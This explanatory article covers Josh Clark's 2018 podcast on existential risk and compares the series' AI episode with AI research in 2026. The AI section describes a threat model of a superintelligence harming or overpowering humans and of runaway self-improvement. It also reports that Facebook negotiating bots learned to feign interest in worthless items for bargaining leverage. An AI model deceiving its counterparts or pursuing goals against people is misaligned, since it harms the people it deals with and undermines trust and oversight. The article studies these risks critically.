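# The End of the World with Josh Clark: the 2018 podcast series on existential risk

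## What is "The End of the World with Josh Clark", and how was it made?

*The End of the World with Josh Clark* is a ten-episode documentary podcast about how humanity could go extinct. Josh Clark, an American podcaster best known as co-host of *Stuff You Should Know*, created and narrated it. HowStuffWorks, the podcast business behind that show, released the series with its new owner, the radio company iHeartMedia, between 7 November and 5 December 2018.

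The series is about existential risks, which are risks that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. In *'AI could send us back to the stone age'*, a TechRadar interview about the series, Clark said that unchecked climate change could throw people back to the Stone Age and still fall outside this definition. The survivors could rebuild over tens of thousands of years, probably faster than the first time, because they would keep at least some of what earlier generations had learned. After an existential catastrophe, he said, "there are no do-overs". That includes futures in which people survive but can never get back to where they were. Nobody has seen a civilisation recover from such a collapse, so whether one counts as existential depends on a guess about how well the survivors would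 do.

Clark came to the subject as a generalist. He studied history and anthropology at the University of Georgia and worked on weekly newspapers before becoming a senior writer at HowStuffWorks, according to Apple TV's short biography, *Josh Clark*. HowStuffWorks began as a reference website in 1998 and launched *Stuff You Should Know* in April 2008 to get more use out of its articles. Clark named the show and tried out a handful of co-hosts before his colleague Chuck Bryant joined him, according to the Stuff You Should Know website. Bryant became the permanent co-host that July.

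Ten years later the show had a very large audience. iHeartMedia's launch announcement for the new series, *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018), credited the show with 1,100 episodes and more than 900 million downloads. The total had reached a billion by the time Clark was a guest on *StarTalk*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast, which announced his appearance in *Friday, We Prepare for the End of the World* (2019). Clark believed it was the first podcast to reach a billion. These counts come from the people who make and sell the show, and they rise quickly. In September 2018 iHeartMedia had said only that the show passed 500 million at some point that year. Even by the lowest figure, many people already knew Clark's voice before he made a series about extinction.

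### Format and release

*The End of the World* is scripted and has a single narrator, with interview clips between stretches of narration and an original score by Point Lobo. On *Stuff You Should Know*, by contrast, Clark and his friend Bryant research each subject separately, then record without a script or time limit, often trying to surprise each other with what they have found.

*Episode 10* (Clark, 2019) reproduces part of the last script as text, and it reads as an essay. Clark starts from *The Sims*, a computer game in which simulated people go to work and clean their toilets. He uses its sales of 125 million copies as a model for how many simulated worlds our descendants might run, and a few paragraphs later he works out the odds that his listeners are simulated themselves. On his main show he also starts with a familiar object before introducing a strange idea, and here he applies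 that method to one long argument. The publisher lists the series as a serial, and the later episodes rely on terms that Clark explains in the early ones. One drawback of the format is that there is no co-host to say that something sounds wrong, so listeners hear an objection only if Clark or one of his interviewees raises it.

The first trailer came out on 17 October 2018, the day of the launch announcement. A second trailer, released a week later, was about artificial intelligence, the only danger to get its own trailer. iHeartMedia promised to release three episodes on 7 November and then one every Wednesday and Friday. It kept to that schedule except in the first week, when it released no Friday episode. The dates, lengths and names below come from the publisher's episode list, iHeartPodcasts' *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018).

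| Date (2018) | Episode | Minutes | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Oct | Trailer | 2 | |
| 24 Oct | Trailer 2: Bill, Elon and Stephen | 1 | |
| 7 Nov | 1. Fermi Paradox | 36 | Anders Sandberg, Seth Shostak, Toby Ord |
| 7 Nov | 2. Great Filter | 43 | Robin Hanson, Ord, Donald Brownlee, Phoebe Cohen |
| 7 Nov | 3. X Risks | 39 | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Hanson, Ord, Sebastian Farquhar |
| 14 Nov | 4. Natural Risks | 37 | Hanson, Ian O'Neill, Ord |
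| 16 Nov | 5. Artificial Intelligence | 41 | Bostrom, Pearce, Farquhar |
| 21 Nov | 6. Biotechnology | 57 | Beth Willis, Lynn Klotz |
| 23 Nov | 7. Physics Experiments | 73 | Don Lincoln, Ben Shlaer, Daniel Whiteson, Eric Johnson |
| 28 Nov | 8. Embracing Catastrophe | 46 | Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg, Farquhar, Johnson |
| 30 Nov | 9. End | 42 | Ord, Farquhar |
| 5 Dec | 10. Simulation Argument (Epilogue) | 48 | Bostrom, Sandberg, Shostak |

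The ten episodes last about seven and three-quarter hours in total, according to running times listed by Moon FM (2018), a podcast directory. The episodes on biotechnology and physics make up more than a quarter of that time. iHeartMedia named nanotechnology alongside those two in its announcement as a technology that humanity must master, but it has no episode of its own.

### A company changing hands

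The series came out while a much larger company was absorbing its publisher. On 13 September 2018, iHeartMedia announced an agreement to buy Stuff Media, the Atlanta company that owned the HowStuffWorks podcasts (iHeartMedia, 2018). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covered the sale in *IHeartMedia buys Atlanta podcasting leaders Stuff Media for reported $55 million* (Ho, 2018). iHeartMedia was in bankruptcy, so the purchase needed court approval. When iHeartMedia announced Clark's series on 17 October, it described Stuff Media as "recently acquired".

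Under the deal, the Stuff Media shows kept their branding and stayed in Atlanta. Conal Byrne, who had run Stuff Media, became head of iHeartMedia's podcast division and continued to run the Atlanta studio. He praises Clark as a storyteller in the launch announcement. The deal explains why the reprinted script credits the series as a production of HowStuffWorks/iHeartRadio.

Most of the work almost certainly predates the sale. The launch announcement came only five weeks after the agreement, which is very little time to make ten scripted episodes and interview sixteen people, one of them three times. By mid-October Clark was already describing how making the series had changed his views. Stuff Media had raised money in 2017, in a round led by the merchant bank The Raine Group, partly to expand its library of shows. An ambitious limited series by its best-known host would fit that plan, although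 neither company mentioned a connection in its announcements.

The new owner, iHeartMedia, could offer a larger audience. It said that more than 90 per cent of Americans heard its radio stations each month, and it had a scheme for promoting podcasts on air. It did not mention the scheme in its announcement of Clark's series.

The episode notes credit only Point Lobo and the interviewees, and list no producer, editor or researcher. Clark evidently had a team, though, since he joked to Tyson that he had made everyone on the production sign a contract not to look him in the eye.

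### What Clark wanted from it

Clark told TechRadar that he took on the subject because he found it "just fascinating" that humans could wipe themselves out by accident. In the launch announcement, he said that while making the series he had gone from being merely interested to believing that "humanity is in real danger of going extinct by our own hand soon". He wanted the ten episodes to persuade listeners of this and to move people, himself included, to act.

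Clark's account of having frightened himself made good publicity in the press release, but he kept to it once the series was out. As Tyson's guest on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, he named AI as the greatest existential risk and said of the experts he had spoken to, "They've convinced me." He said that the more he had looked into it, the more possible it seemed. *The End of the World* is therefore best heard as a recent convert's argument, and it matters a good deal who converted him.

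### The sixteen interviewees

Five of the sixteen are philosophers. Four of them, Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg and Farquhar, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded. The fifth, David Pearce, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which favours using technology to change human nature. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming life that spreads through space. Eric Johnson is a law professor at the University of Oklahoma.

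Natural scientists are the largest group of guests, though most appear only once. Don Lincoln of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, Daniel Whiteson of the University of California, Irvine, and the cosmologist Ben Shlaer speak in the physics episode. Seth Shostak works on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Donald Brownlee is an astrobiologist who co-originated the Rare Earth hypothesis with one other scientist, Ian O'Neill is an astrophysicist and science writer, and Phoebe Cohen is a paleontologist. The biotechnology episode has two guests, both with backgrounds in oversight: Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Beth Willis, who used to chair a community advisory committee on containment laboratories.

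The four philosophers from Oxford's FHI are a quarter of the sixteen interviewees but make half of the appearances, 17 of 34. Ord is in six episodes, Bostrom and Farquhar in four each, and Sandberg in three. This is a rough measure, since an appearance may last a few sentences or half an episode. At least one of the four speaks in every episode except the two longest, on biotechnology and physics. They are also the only interviewees in episode 9, where Clark tells his listeners what to do.

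Some episodes include people who work in the field under discussion, and others don't. In the physics episode, working particle physicists discuss whether their research is safe. The biotechnology episode has no one who currently works on dangerous pathogens, and the AI episode has no one who builds AI systems, since all three interviewees are philosophers. This doesn't make the philosophers wrong, but it means that on AI, the risk he came to fear most, Clark relied on a small group of people who shared a vocabulary and, mostly, an employer.

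Clark told Tyson that the series is "largely based on the work of a guy named Nick Bostrom", who had been warning about existential risks for twenty years and had largely shaped how people understand them. Clark interviewed Bostrom three times. On the third occasion, Bostrom's assistant told him that Bostrom put every media request through a cost-benefit analysis, and Clark was pleased to have passed each time. He concluded that Bostrom was willing to cover the same ground again because he was "talking through me" to reach more people. Tyson and his co-host suspected that the billion downloads had also helped persuade Bostrom.

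The story is funny but also a fair description of the arrangement. Clark had an audience for Bostrom's ideas, which few people outside universities had come across. He had come to share Bostrom's aim, so he saw nothing to object to. Listeners who want an independent check on Bostrom's reasoning will have to look elsewhere.

### The institute behind the series

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. Its researchers studied questions about humanity's long-term prospects that most academics considered too large or speculative, including what the worst dangers are, how to reason under deep uncertainty, and what future technologies will make possible. They also worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which is why philosophers discuss aliens in Clark's first episode. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in the *Journal of Evolution and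 Technology* in 2002, three years before the institute was founded.

Clark made the series at a good time. According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring two years later, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* how a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day.

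Why the faculty did this is less clear, because the detailed accounts come from the institute's side. The closing statement attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds". According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, Sandberg accepts part of the responsibility in his final report on the institute, where he says that more work on university politics and faculty relations might have been needed to prevent the closure. The LessWrong post *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down* reproduces a statement from Oxford that the philosophy blog Daily Nous obtained. In it, the university gave no reason for the decision but called it difficult, thanked the researchers, and said that others at Oxford would probably continue to work in the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the institute's offshoots, had already become independent.

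## How does the series argue that humanity could soon go extinct?

Clark argues that because the universe looks empty, something must keep life from spreading through it. That obstacle may still lie ahead of humanity, in technologies that people are only now learning to use. A vast number of future lives depends on overcoming it, and people are badly suited to doing so, so Clark ends by asking his listeners to organise. The weakest step is the inference from an empty sky to a future danger, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on it.

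### An empty galaxy

The first episode is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life in a universe so old and large. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it in 1950 when he asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation whose ships travelled at one per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

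Clark concludes that we are probably alone. We might see no aliens because they are hiding or prefer to stay at home, but he objects that any such explanation has to hold for every civilisation, and for every group within each one, for as long as they last. A single exception could have spread across the galaxy by now.

This works well against explanations that depend on what aliens want, but less well against the possibility that people have hardly looked. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues compared the search for radio signals so far to examining roughly a hot tub's worth of water from all the Earth's oceans. Clark can reply that a civilisation which had filled the galaxy would be hard to miss even in a small sample, but that assumes its activities would look artificial to us.

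### The Great Filter

The second episode presents Robin Hanson's explanation for the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. A lifeless planet must go through a series of steps before it produces a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, multicellular animals, and tool use. If almost no planets complete the series, at least one step must be extremely difficult, or several must be fairly difficult. Hanson calls the total obstacle the Great Filter.

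Humanity's prospects depend on where the filter lies. If the hard part was getting life started, humanity has already been lucky and may face no comparable barrier ahead. Donald Brownlee's Rare Earth hypothesis also puts much of the difficulty behind us, since it holds that microbes may be common but that complex life needs a rare set of conditions. If those early steps are easy, though, many civilisations must have reached our stage and then failed. Clark refers readers of his reprinted script to essays by Hanson and by Bostrom, who hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless. Fossils there would suggest that life starts easily, which would make it likelier that the filter is still to come, and more complex fossils would be even worse news.

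Clark argues that if humanity still has to pass through a filter, that filter consists of existential risks, and we seem to be entering it now.

Two of Clark's interviewees, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, had already undermined this step in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which they released with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in June 2018, five months before the series. They criticise how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. People usually enter one best guess for each factor. The three argue that this hides how little anyone knows, because some factors are uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude.

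"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, where life has to clear nine hurdles. If the chance of clearing each hurdle is exactly one in ten, life clears all nine around one star in a billion, so there should be about 100 inhabited systems. The chance of finding none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If each chance could instead be anything from zero to one in five, the average number of inhabited systems is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to more than one in five, because a few very low chances can make the product of all nine very small.

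"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges that reflect the actual state of scientific knowledge. Before counting the silence itself as evidence, it finds a somewhat better than even chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and about a two in five chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With those odds, the silence is no great surprise, and explaining it doesn't require civilisations like ours to reliably destroy themselves. The silence still raises the probability of a late filter a little, but it mostly suggests that one of the early steps is very hard, because scientists know least about those steps.

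Katja Grace, then a philosophy student, countered in 2010 that we should favour theories on which many creatures are in our position. Worlds where life often gets this far and then fails contain many such creatures, so on this principle the filter is more likely to be ahead of us. Philosophers disagree about the principle, which has strange consequences in other cases. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect the filter in this century rather than ten thousand years from now, so Clark has to rely on the technologies themselves to argue that extinction could come soon.

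### No second try

The third episode explains why these technologies need a different kind of caution. People usually make things safe by trial and error, as engineers did with flying, partly by studying crashes. But nobody would be left after an extinction to study what went wrong. Bostrom made this point in 2002, and it is the strongest part of the series because it doesn't depend on claims about aliens or on any estimate of how likely a disaster is.

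Clark also borrows Bostrom's grid, which sorts disasters by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person to the whole world and, in later versions, to future generations. Severity runs from endurable harms to terminal ones. Clark supplies his own examples, including the death of a baseball mascot, which is as severe as possible for the victim but tiny in scope. Another is nuclear war, which has an enormous scope, though Clark ranks it, along with climate change, among the things humanity would probably survive. Existential risks sit in the corner of the grid where both scope and severity are greatest.

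The ranking is defensible if the only question is whether anyone would survive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would still leave a few billion alive. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at about one in 1,000, and gave the same figure for climate change. Both are much lower than his figures for engineered pandemics and AI.

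Considering each danger separately misses how one can make another more likely. In a programme about how the world might end, PBS, the American public broadcaster, gave an 18 per cent chance that a rise in carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million would bring temperatures last seen about 15 million years ago, when seas were tens of metres higher. It also pointed out that warming destabilises human systems as well as natural ones. Governments dealing with famine and mass migration would be worse at overseeing dangerous laboratories, and more likely to fight. Ord allows for this by calling such things "risk factors", which make other catastrophes likelier even if they could not end humanity alone. The grid's definitions therefore still hold, but classing a danger as "survivable" does not by itself show that it is less urgent.

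### Counting the people who might live

Clark wants listeners to feel how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, so he counts the lives extinction would prevent. The low estimate, from Bostrom, leaves out space travel and assumes only that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at any time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> (ten thousand trillion) lives of about 100 years each.

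Bostrom's high estimate is 10<sup>52</sup>. He supposes that people or their successors spread through the reachable universe and use the energy of its stars to run computers, and that most future minds are software running on those computers. He also assumes that software can have experiences and that a simulated lifetime counts as much as a biological one. The estimate depends on all of these assumptions, and each is open to dispute.

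Even the low figure can outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10<sup>8</sup>, would be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people today. Many philosophers take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, since nobody can estimate probabilities so finely and a small mistake in one would reverse the conclusion. Others deny that failing to create people is a loss at all, because nobody suffers it.

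A less obvious problem is how long the danger lasts. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive about five more. At a billion lives a century, that is five billion lives, far fewer than 10<sup>16</sup>. The higher the risk, the fewer future lives there are likely to be, unless the risk later falls sharply and stays low. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection at length.

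Clark attributes that fall in risk to technological maturity, which the series defines as the point at which humanity has its most dangerous technologies fully under control. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, to mean having nearly all the abilities that technology could ever give. A civilisation could meet his definition without being safe. Clark's definition includes safety, so it describes a goal, and he still has to show that people can reach it and that the control would last for millions of years.

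Extinction in the near future would kill everyone now alive, so the argument does not depend on these numbers. A one-in-six chance of that, or even one in a hundred, would justify far more effort than governments currently make, whatever one thinks about software minds.

### Dangers from nature

Clark then looks at what could kill everyone. The publisher's notes to *Natural Risks*, the fourth episode of The End Of The World with Josh Clark, list gamma-ray bursts, supernovae and a runaway greenhouse effect. Humanity has always lived with dangers like these, and because everyone lives on one planet, we are all exposed to whatever happens to it.

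The natural threats are the least likely in the series. In 2021, Ord told Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, that he put the risk of extinction from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, with supervolcanoes the largest known part. Our species has survived for at least 2,000 centuries, which supports a low estimate. If the risk were one in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, while at one in 10,000 it would be about 82 per cent.

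The comparison supports Clark's main argument. If nature were the chief danger, it would be hard to defend the claim that humanity could soon go extinct. But the same record is no reason to think that technologies only a few decades old are safe.

### Dangers from laboratories

Clark devotes the next episode to artificial intelligence, then turns to biotechnology. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed around 50 million people, perhaps three per cent of everyone alive. Clark worries that researchers are making pathogens more dangerous than natural ones in order to study them, and that nobody knows how many laboratories do this. He is mainly concerned about accidents.

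Lynn Klotz, one of Clark's two guests, published a simple calculation of the risk of a laboratory escape with Edward Sylvester in 2012. They assumed that a laboratory working with a potential pandemic pathogen has a 0.3 per cent chance of letting one escape in any year. At that rate, a single laboratory would take more than 500 years to reach an 80 per cent chance of an escape, but the 42 institutions they counted doing such work would together reach it in under 13 years.

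The sum shows how small risks add up, but it doesn't show that an escape would cause extinction. Most escapes would infect few people or none, and even a terrible pandemic would probably miss some isolated communities. Covid-19, wherever it came from, killed millions of people without coming close to threatening the species. Ord worries more that engineering could remove the limits that evolution tends to place on natural diseases, and that somebody might do it on purpose. He put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next hundred years. That number is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

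The physics episode covers disasters that particle experiments might cause. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. A collision might also tip empty space into a more stable state, and that change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

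Physicists have a good answer to the worry that a collider could make a black hole that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays have been striking the planet for billions of years at higher energies than the collider reaches. According to CERN, which runs the collider, they have already produced as many collisions here as about a million runs of its experiments. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the gap in 2008 by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and still exist.

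Eric Johnson, the law professor among the guests, is more interested in who gets to decide. In a 2009 article on the collider, he asked how a court could judge such a case when nearly everyone qualified to testify had a stake in the experiment. Ord and Sandberg raise a related worry in *Probing the Improbable*, written with Rafaela Hillerbrand. Suppose a scientific argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake then matters far more than the figure the argument produced. A tiny probability in a safety report is therefore only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, though this doesn't make the collider dangerous. Independent arguments that reach the same answer, as they do in this case, are better evidence of safety than an even smaller probability from a single argument.

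### Why people don't act, and what Clark asks of them

By the eighth episode, Clark has listed the dangers and asks why people do so little about them. He partly blames cognitive bias. In a well-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. If feelings barely respond to a hundredfold increase in birds, they are unlikely to respond properly to 10<sup>16</sup> people.

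Clark also blames failures of coordination. A country that slows down risky research bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit, so each government has a reason to leave the job to others. Most of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't vote or pay, and he complains that we treat these future generations as freeloaders.

Clark thinks it is impossible to stop dangerous research, since someone somewhere would carry on, and so humanity can only escape the danger by reaching technological maturity. This is too strong as a general claim. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the mid-1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. The United States stopped funding certain experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses from 2014 to 2017. Most countries have given up biological weapons by treaty.

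But these examples also show that restraint doesn't always hold. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing that treaty. And on 25 November 2018, between Clark's seventh and eighth episodes, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had helped to create gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The agreement didn't stop him, though it may well have discouraged others.

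People can slow particular lines of research for years, but stopping all research permanently seems unachievable. Bostrom wouldn't want that, because humanity would lose most of its potential if it never developed further, and he defines such a loss as an existential catastrophe. He has long favoured developing protective technologies first and delaying dangerous ones where possible. This approach is more useful than choosing between stopping science and letting it run, and it fits Clark's conclusion better than the claim that nothing can be stopped.

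In episode 9 Clark says that surviving the next century or two will require everyone to become informed and get involved, and he asks listeners to build a movement that supports science done safely. The environmental movement is a partial precedent, since public pressure gave politicians a reason to pass laws whose benefits were widely spread and slow to arrive. But environmentalists could point to dirty rivers and smog, while a movement against extinction would have to get people to act on events that have never happened, which Clark has just said people are bad at. He also leaves the hardest decisions, about which research to slow and who should have the power to slow it, to the people who join the movement.

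### The epilogue

In the last episode Clark asks whether any of this is happening in the real world. Bostrom's simulation argument concerns computer simulations detailed enough to contain conscious people who take their world to be real. Clark reasons that if our descendants ran as many simulations of their ancestors as there were copies of *The Sims* sold, there would be 125 million simulated histories and only one real one, so he puts our chance of being real at one in 125 million. The script gives the chance that we are simulated as 99.999992 per cent, omitting a nine from the correct figure of 99.9999992. Clark says that even one simulation would leave us with no better than even odds of being real.

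Clark gets this result by assuming that the simulations will happen. Bostrom concludes instead that one of three possibilities is true, as the philosophy podcast Philosophize This! explains in *Episode #095*: humans die out before they can build such simulations, they lose interest in building them, or we are very probably living in one. Bostrom stresses in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument depends on claims about future technology that are far from obvious. He also separates it from the old sceptical worry that a demon might be deceiving us, whereas Clark uses Descartes's dream to support the idea that we couldn't tell a simulation from reality.

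Some algebra shows how much the assumption matters. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to run simulations, and *N* the average number of histories each of those civilisations simulates. If each simulated history has as many people as a real one, the share of all people who are simulated is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). Clark in effect sets *f* to 1 and *N* to 125 million. If only one civilisation in a billion ran simulations, with the same *N*, the share would drop to about 11 per cent.

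The epilogue therefore fits awkwardly with the nine episodes before it. The more convincing Clark's warnings about extinction are, the smaller *f* becomes, and the more likely we are to be real.

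## What does the series say about artificial intelligence, and how does that compare with AI in 2026?

In the fifth episode, Clark argues that people may build a superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond that of any human, before they know how to make it care about them. It would harm people not out of hatred but because they were in the way of its goal. Much of this still holds in 2026, since AI now speeds up AI research and its makers still can't fully explain their systems or guarantee how they will behave. But Clark feared a machine that would take its instructions too literally, whereas today's systems learned from human writing and usually understand what people mean.

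Because its guests are all philosophers, the episode explains why an AI's goal might be dangerous better than it explains how engineers build AI. One guest, Farquhar, later became a machine-learning researcher and in 2024 published a method for detecting made-up answers from language models.

Clark came to see AI as the greatest existential risk. He told StarTalk that everybody who studies such risks agrees, which is an exaggeration. FHI surveyed experts at a 2008 conference, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent for superintelligent AI and the same for nanotechnology weapons. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction.

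He also thought that AI could be the greatest invention in history. In his TechRadar interview, he said it could lead either to a machine that meets every human need or to a takeover that makes us "the chimpanzees of the 21st century". He wouldn't put a date on either, but told Tyson that it could conceivably happen at any time because the components already existed. That doesn't follow, because something can be possible and still need years of work. In 2018, no AI system could write a useful program on request.

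### From a factory robot to networks that learn

The episode opens with the death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and the arm of an automated retrieval machine struck and killed him. Many accounts call him the first person killed by a robot. The machine had no intentions and could not detect him, so his death fits Clark's theme of harm without malice. But factories could respond by adding better barriers and sensors, while Clark mainly argues that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

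He then describes a machine that sorts red balls from green ones. With hand-coded rules, a programmer has to spell out what counts as red, in what light, and what to do with a ball that is slightly orange, adding another rule for every exception. A neural network instead consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers. Engineers don't write a rule for red. They show the network an example, compare its answer with the right one, adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this millions of times.

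Clark told Tyson that the breakthrough came in about 2006, when researchers began using YouTube to teach neural networks what a cat looks like. He has merged two events. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published an influential way of training many-layered networks in 2006, but Google's cat experiment came in 2012, the same year as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded most of the field. AlexNet was trained on more than a million photographs that people had labelled by hand. TechRadar was therefore wrong about many of the best systems of the time when it wrote, in its summary of the episode, that AI no longer needs human supervision.

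Clark was right about where the field was heading. He told TechRadar that a machine good only at chess is still just a machine, but one that can also do taxes, speak Spanish and pick out apple pie recipes is getting close to human. A single language model can now do all of these at least passably. Clark didn't foresee how this would happen. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, five months before the episode, and few people expected that predicting the next word of a text would lead to general ability.

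### Inside the black box

Nobody writes a network's rules, so nobody can simply read them, and Clark worries that we can't see how our AI thinks. One of his examples is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. In their 2016 paper, which covers 78 diseases, Deep Patient gave a patient who would go on to develop a disease a higher risk than one who wouldn't about 77 per cent of the time. That was better than the other computer methods the researchers tried, but they didn't compare it with doctors, so the study doesn't show that it outperformed them. Deep Patient is still a fair example of Clark's worry, because Joel Dudley, who led the team, told *MIT Technology Review* that they could build such models without knowing how they worked.

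The Facebook negotiating bots are a weaker example. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, first by imitating human negotiators and then by practising against each other for points. When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from normal English, because they earned points for good deals but not for grammar. Calling the result their "own language" makes it sound more sophisticated than anyone showed it to be. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they held one program fixed while the other learned. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. A more worrying result got less attention: the bots learned on their own to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them, so that they could give them up later as a concession.

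Clark's general point still holds. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, long aimed to explain their mechanisms in full. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) says Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

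AI models are no longer complete black boxes. Anthropic has trained its AI model, Claude, to translate some of its own internal activity into readable text. There are also signs that networks are more orderly inside than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes experiments by the company Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The post adds that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether this holds for those laboratories' models. These partial tools can catch some problems but can't yet show that a model is free of problems.

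### The intelligence explosion

The episode centres on an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Clark told TechRadar that once an AI writes better algorithms than any human can, "we are toast".

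The episode treats self-improvement as theoretical, which it no longer is. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

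Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's researchers had not initially expected such a result, though. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

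*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, AI progress can double in pace only if methods improve more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If each contributes half of normal progress, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. If methods contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

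Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of computers doesn't change, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much work, since the square root of nine is three. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to roughly ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She acknowledges that her figure depends on a very simple model. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

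An explosion depends on whether AI's capacity for research grows faster than the research needed for each improvement, a question Good left out. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much research as the last one. If the last improvement more than doubled the amount of research that AI can do, progress speeds up. If it added less, progress slows unless people supply more computers or staff. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

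Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Good's first step, in which AI helps to build better AI, is now happening. His "unquestionably" was always too strong, though, and nobody has yet seen the runaway that Clark feared.

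### Harm without malice

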